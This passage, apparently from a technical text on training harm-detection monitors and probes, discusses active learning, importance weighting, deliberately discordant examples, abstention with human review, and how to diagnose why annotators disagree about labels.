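Active learning chooses which examples to label, usually the ones the current tool is least sure about. This is roughly the reverse of a confidence filter, and it can be very efficient. Recall the monitor whose cut-off could lie anywhere between scores of 4 and 7. An expert labels a request at 5.5. If it is harmful, the cut-off lies between 4 and 5.5, so the next request to label is at 4.75. Each label halves the range, and after ten labels it is

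$$\frac{3}{2^{10}} \approx 0.003.$$

Ten randomly chosen requests from the same region would leave a range of about 0.5 on average.

The calculation assumes that every label is right. One wrong label discards the half that contains the true cut-off, and later labels can't bring it back. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent annotators raises that to 75% but takes three times as many labels.

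If the requests really are ambiguous, no sharp cut-off exists. Suppose the probability of harm rises gradually with the score $x$, as $\sigma(x - m)$, where $m$ is the midpoint. Even if all ten labels came from requests exactly at $m$, the standard error of the estimated midpoint would be about 0.63. Reducing it to 0.003 would take more than 400,000 labels.

For preference data, *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) proposes collecting comparisons for each pair of answers in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the first answer wins. This value is 0.25 for a 50–50 pair and 0.09 for a 90–10 pair, so the 50–50 pair would receive almost three times as many comparisons.

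This measure alone doesn't separate useful close pairs from useless ones. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a comparison is informative if its outcome is uncertain and the two answers differ a lot in their features. People may split evenly between two near-paraphrases, but their choices reveal little about what they value. Comparing a correct, plain answer with a wrong, polished one is much more informative, but a strict margin filter removes such pairs.

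### The bias of actively chosen data

Active learning produces a biased sample too, with too many unusual examples instead of too many typical ones. Farquhar and colleagues correct this with weights. For a pool of $N$ examples from which a team labels $M$, the weight of the $m$-th is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the team chose that example at that step. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 labels, a first example chosen at ten times the rate of random sampling gets a weight of 0.19. One chosen at a tenth of the random rate gets 9.1. Every unlabelled example must have some chance of selection, which a team can ensure by choosing at random every so often.

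The correction removed the bias from the estimated loss, but while it improved linear regression, it slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the worse result to a second bias. A flexible model overfits its training data, which makes its training loss too low, while actively chosen examples are harder than average, which makes the loss too high. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the result worse.

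It's not obvious which case a probe resembles, because it is linear but can overfit like a large network when it has thousands of dimensions and few examples. Testing is simpler because the weights can no longer distort training. Farquhar and colleagues recommend them whenever a team evaluates a finished model on actively chosen examples. The same should apply to setting a monitor's threshold, because unweighted difficult cases would give the wrong false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic.

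A worse problem is that an uncertain example may be garbled or unanswerable. A probe may give the network scan a probability near 0.5 however many similar requests experts label, so a rule that always picks the least certain example would keep choosing it. One way to avoid this is to train several probes on different samples and choose the examples to which they give different probabilities. If they all give the scan about 0.5, it won't be chosen.

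Neither rule will find the probe's confident mistakes. In the simplified version of Jayabahu's game, the probe fitted only to allies gave rival trials scores far from zero, so a search for uncertain trials would have missed them. A random sample of trials would have revealed the problem.

### What active selection has achieved recently

Results on preference data are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on fresh comparisons of the models' own answers. It compared choosing pairs at random with active selection, which picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. Active selection didn't consistently improve win rates and took about 20 times as long per cycle. Its one clear benefit was that none of the active runs with Gemma-2B collapsed, while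 some random runs did.

That method combines uncertain prompts with clear pairs, so it doesn't test either one alone. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more ways of choosing pairs, including random pairs, the pairs with the most uncertain outcome, and pairs that could plausibly have a large gap in quality. It measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several small networks on top of a fixed language model. The large-gap methods did best, both for reward models and for models trained on the data, and matched earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the comparisons.

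This supports using clear pairs, but Melikidze and colleagues chose pairs before knowing the labels and kept the result whatever the judge decided, whereas a filter drops pairs after labelling. The judge was also a language model, so the experiment didn't measure performance on questions that divide people.

Active selection has sometimes failed to help when the labels came from people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks with crowd-sourced preferences, and none of the active versions outperformed its random counterpart. By contrast, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistently higher reward-model accuracy than existing methods, and a guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the problem.

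Activations can also guide the choice of examples. *KA2L* (2026) uses a probe on a model's hidden states to detect what the model doesn't know, with an AUROC of up to 0.91 on trivia questions, and uses the results to guide active learning. Cruder measures don't seem to work. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, found that simple statistics of the activations correlated at most 0.33 with how useful an example was in a prompt. Neither study chose training examples for a monitoring probe.

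### Adding discordant cases on purpose

A team that already suspects a misleading cue can write its own examples instead of searching for uncertain ones. For instance, it can write requests in all four combinations of harmful or harmless purpose and alarming or mild vocabulary. If there are equal numbers of each combination and the vocabulary is equally strong in both classes, the cue has the same average in harmful and harmless requests, so the difference in means no longer includes it. The labels are reliable because the writer decides each request's purpose.

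Including too many discordant cases can also skew the result. In the example with the agreement filter, including the dropped requests at twice their natural frequency turns the difference in means 17° to the other side of harmful purpose, so that mild vocabulary counts as a sign of harm. A team that deliberately collects discordant cases can weight them down to their natural share, if it knows roughly what that share is.

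Real discordant cases may be rare, but a few can be enough to start with. When Tyagi and Heimersheim had ten or fewer spam emails, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on average. Doubling the number of spam examples with a language model's imitations helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but increasing it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse. They suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. This suggests that anyone generating discordant cases should generate ordinary examples with the same model too, since otherwise a probe could use style to tell them apart.

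This remedy only works for cues that someone has already thought of. Writing requests in mild language, for example, doesn't stop a probe from relying on length or format.

### A third answer and the option to abstain

An unsure annotator who has to choose between "harmful" and "harmless" may pick one at random. Pavlovic and colleagues let annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit, and in one version counted "unsure" as half a "yes". A developer can also make "undecided" a separate class, as in the three-way truth probes, but the class needs a clear definition. Afsharrad and colleagues' middle level covers both "these answers are equally good" and "I can't tell", and only the first is evidence that the scores should be equal.

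The finished tool can also abstain by sending a request to a human reviewer. Suppose we assign a loss of 50 to a missed harmful request, 2 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a human review. If the probability of harm is $p$, the expected loss is $50p$ for allowing the request and $2(1-p)$ for blocking it. Review therefore has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 0.01 and 0.75. The network scan, at $p = 0.5$, would go to a reviewer.

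This only works with reasonable probabilities. If the scale is too steep, as in the earlier example, the monitor will allow or block many doubtful requests without review. Too much caution leaves more for people to check. Radharapu and colleagues found that their probe's high-confidence verdicts were more accurate, but there were fewer of them.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer gets the answer right, but a reviewer would have to guess about the network scan too. Asking the user what the scan is for may work better, although an intruder can lie.

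### Which remedy suits which doubt

When annotators are uncertain because they don't know the answer, as with the small-town mayor, active learning can select the examples where looking it up would help most. A soft label is a poor choice here because it would train the tool to reproduce the annotators' guesses.

When an example is ambiguous, such as "the chicken is ready to eat", adding annotators only measures their disagreement more precisely. Soft labels or an "undecided" class therefore suit training, and asking for context suits use. Importance weighting helps keep ambiguous examples at their natural frequency, but it can't label them.

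Disagreement over values is harder to learn from, because a soft label doesn't show who disagrees. A 60–40 split on whether eating meat is wrong could come from ten hesitant people or from two groups that are each certain. The split also depends on who is recruited. If the first group made up half of the annotators instead of 60%, the label would change to 50–50 without anyone changing their mind. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a shared competition on learning from disagreement, therefore has one task for predicting the split and another for predicting how each annotator would label an item. A model that predicts individual labels lets a developer choose openly how much weight each group gets, though it doesn't make that choice easier to justify.

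A team can find out why its annotators disagree by taking a sample of the examples they disagree on and giving them missing information, such as a reference book or the user's purpose. If the book settles the disagreement, the annotators lacked knowledge. If the purpose settles it, the example was ambiguous. If they still disagree with both, the disagreement is probably about values. The team can do this only if it has kept the doubtful examples and the individual votes.
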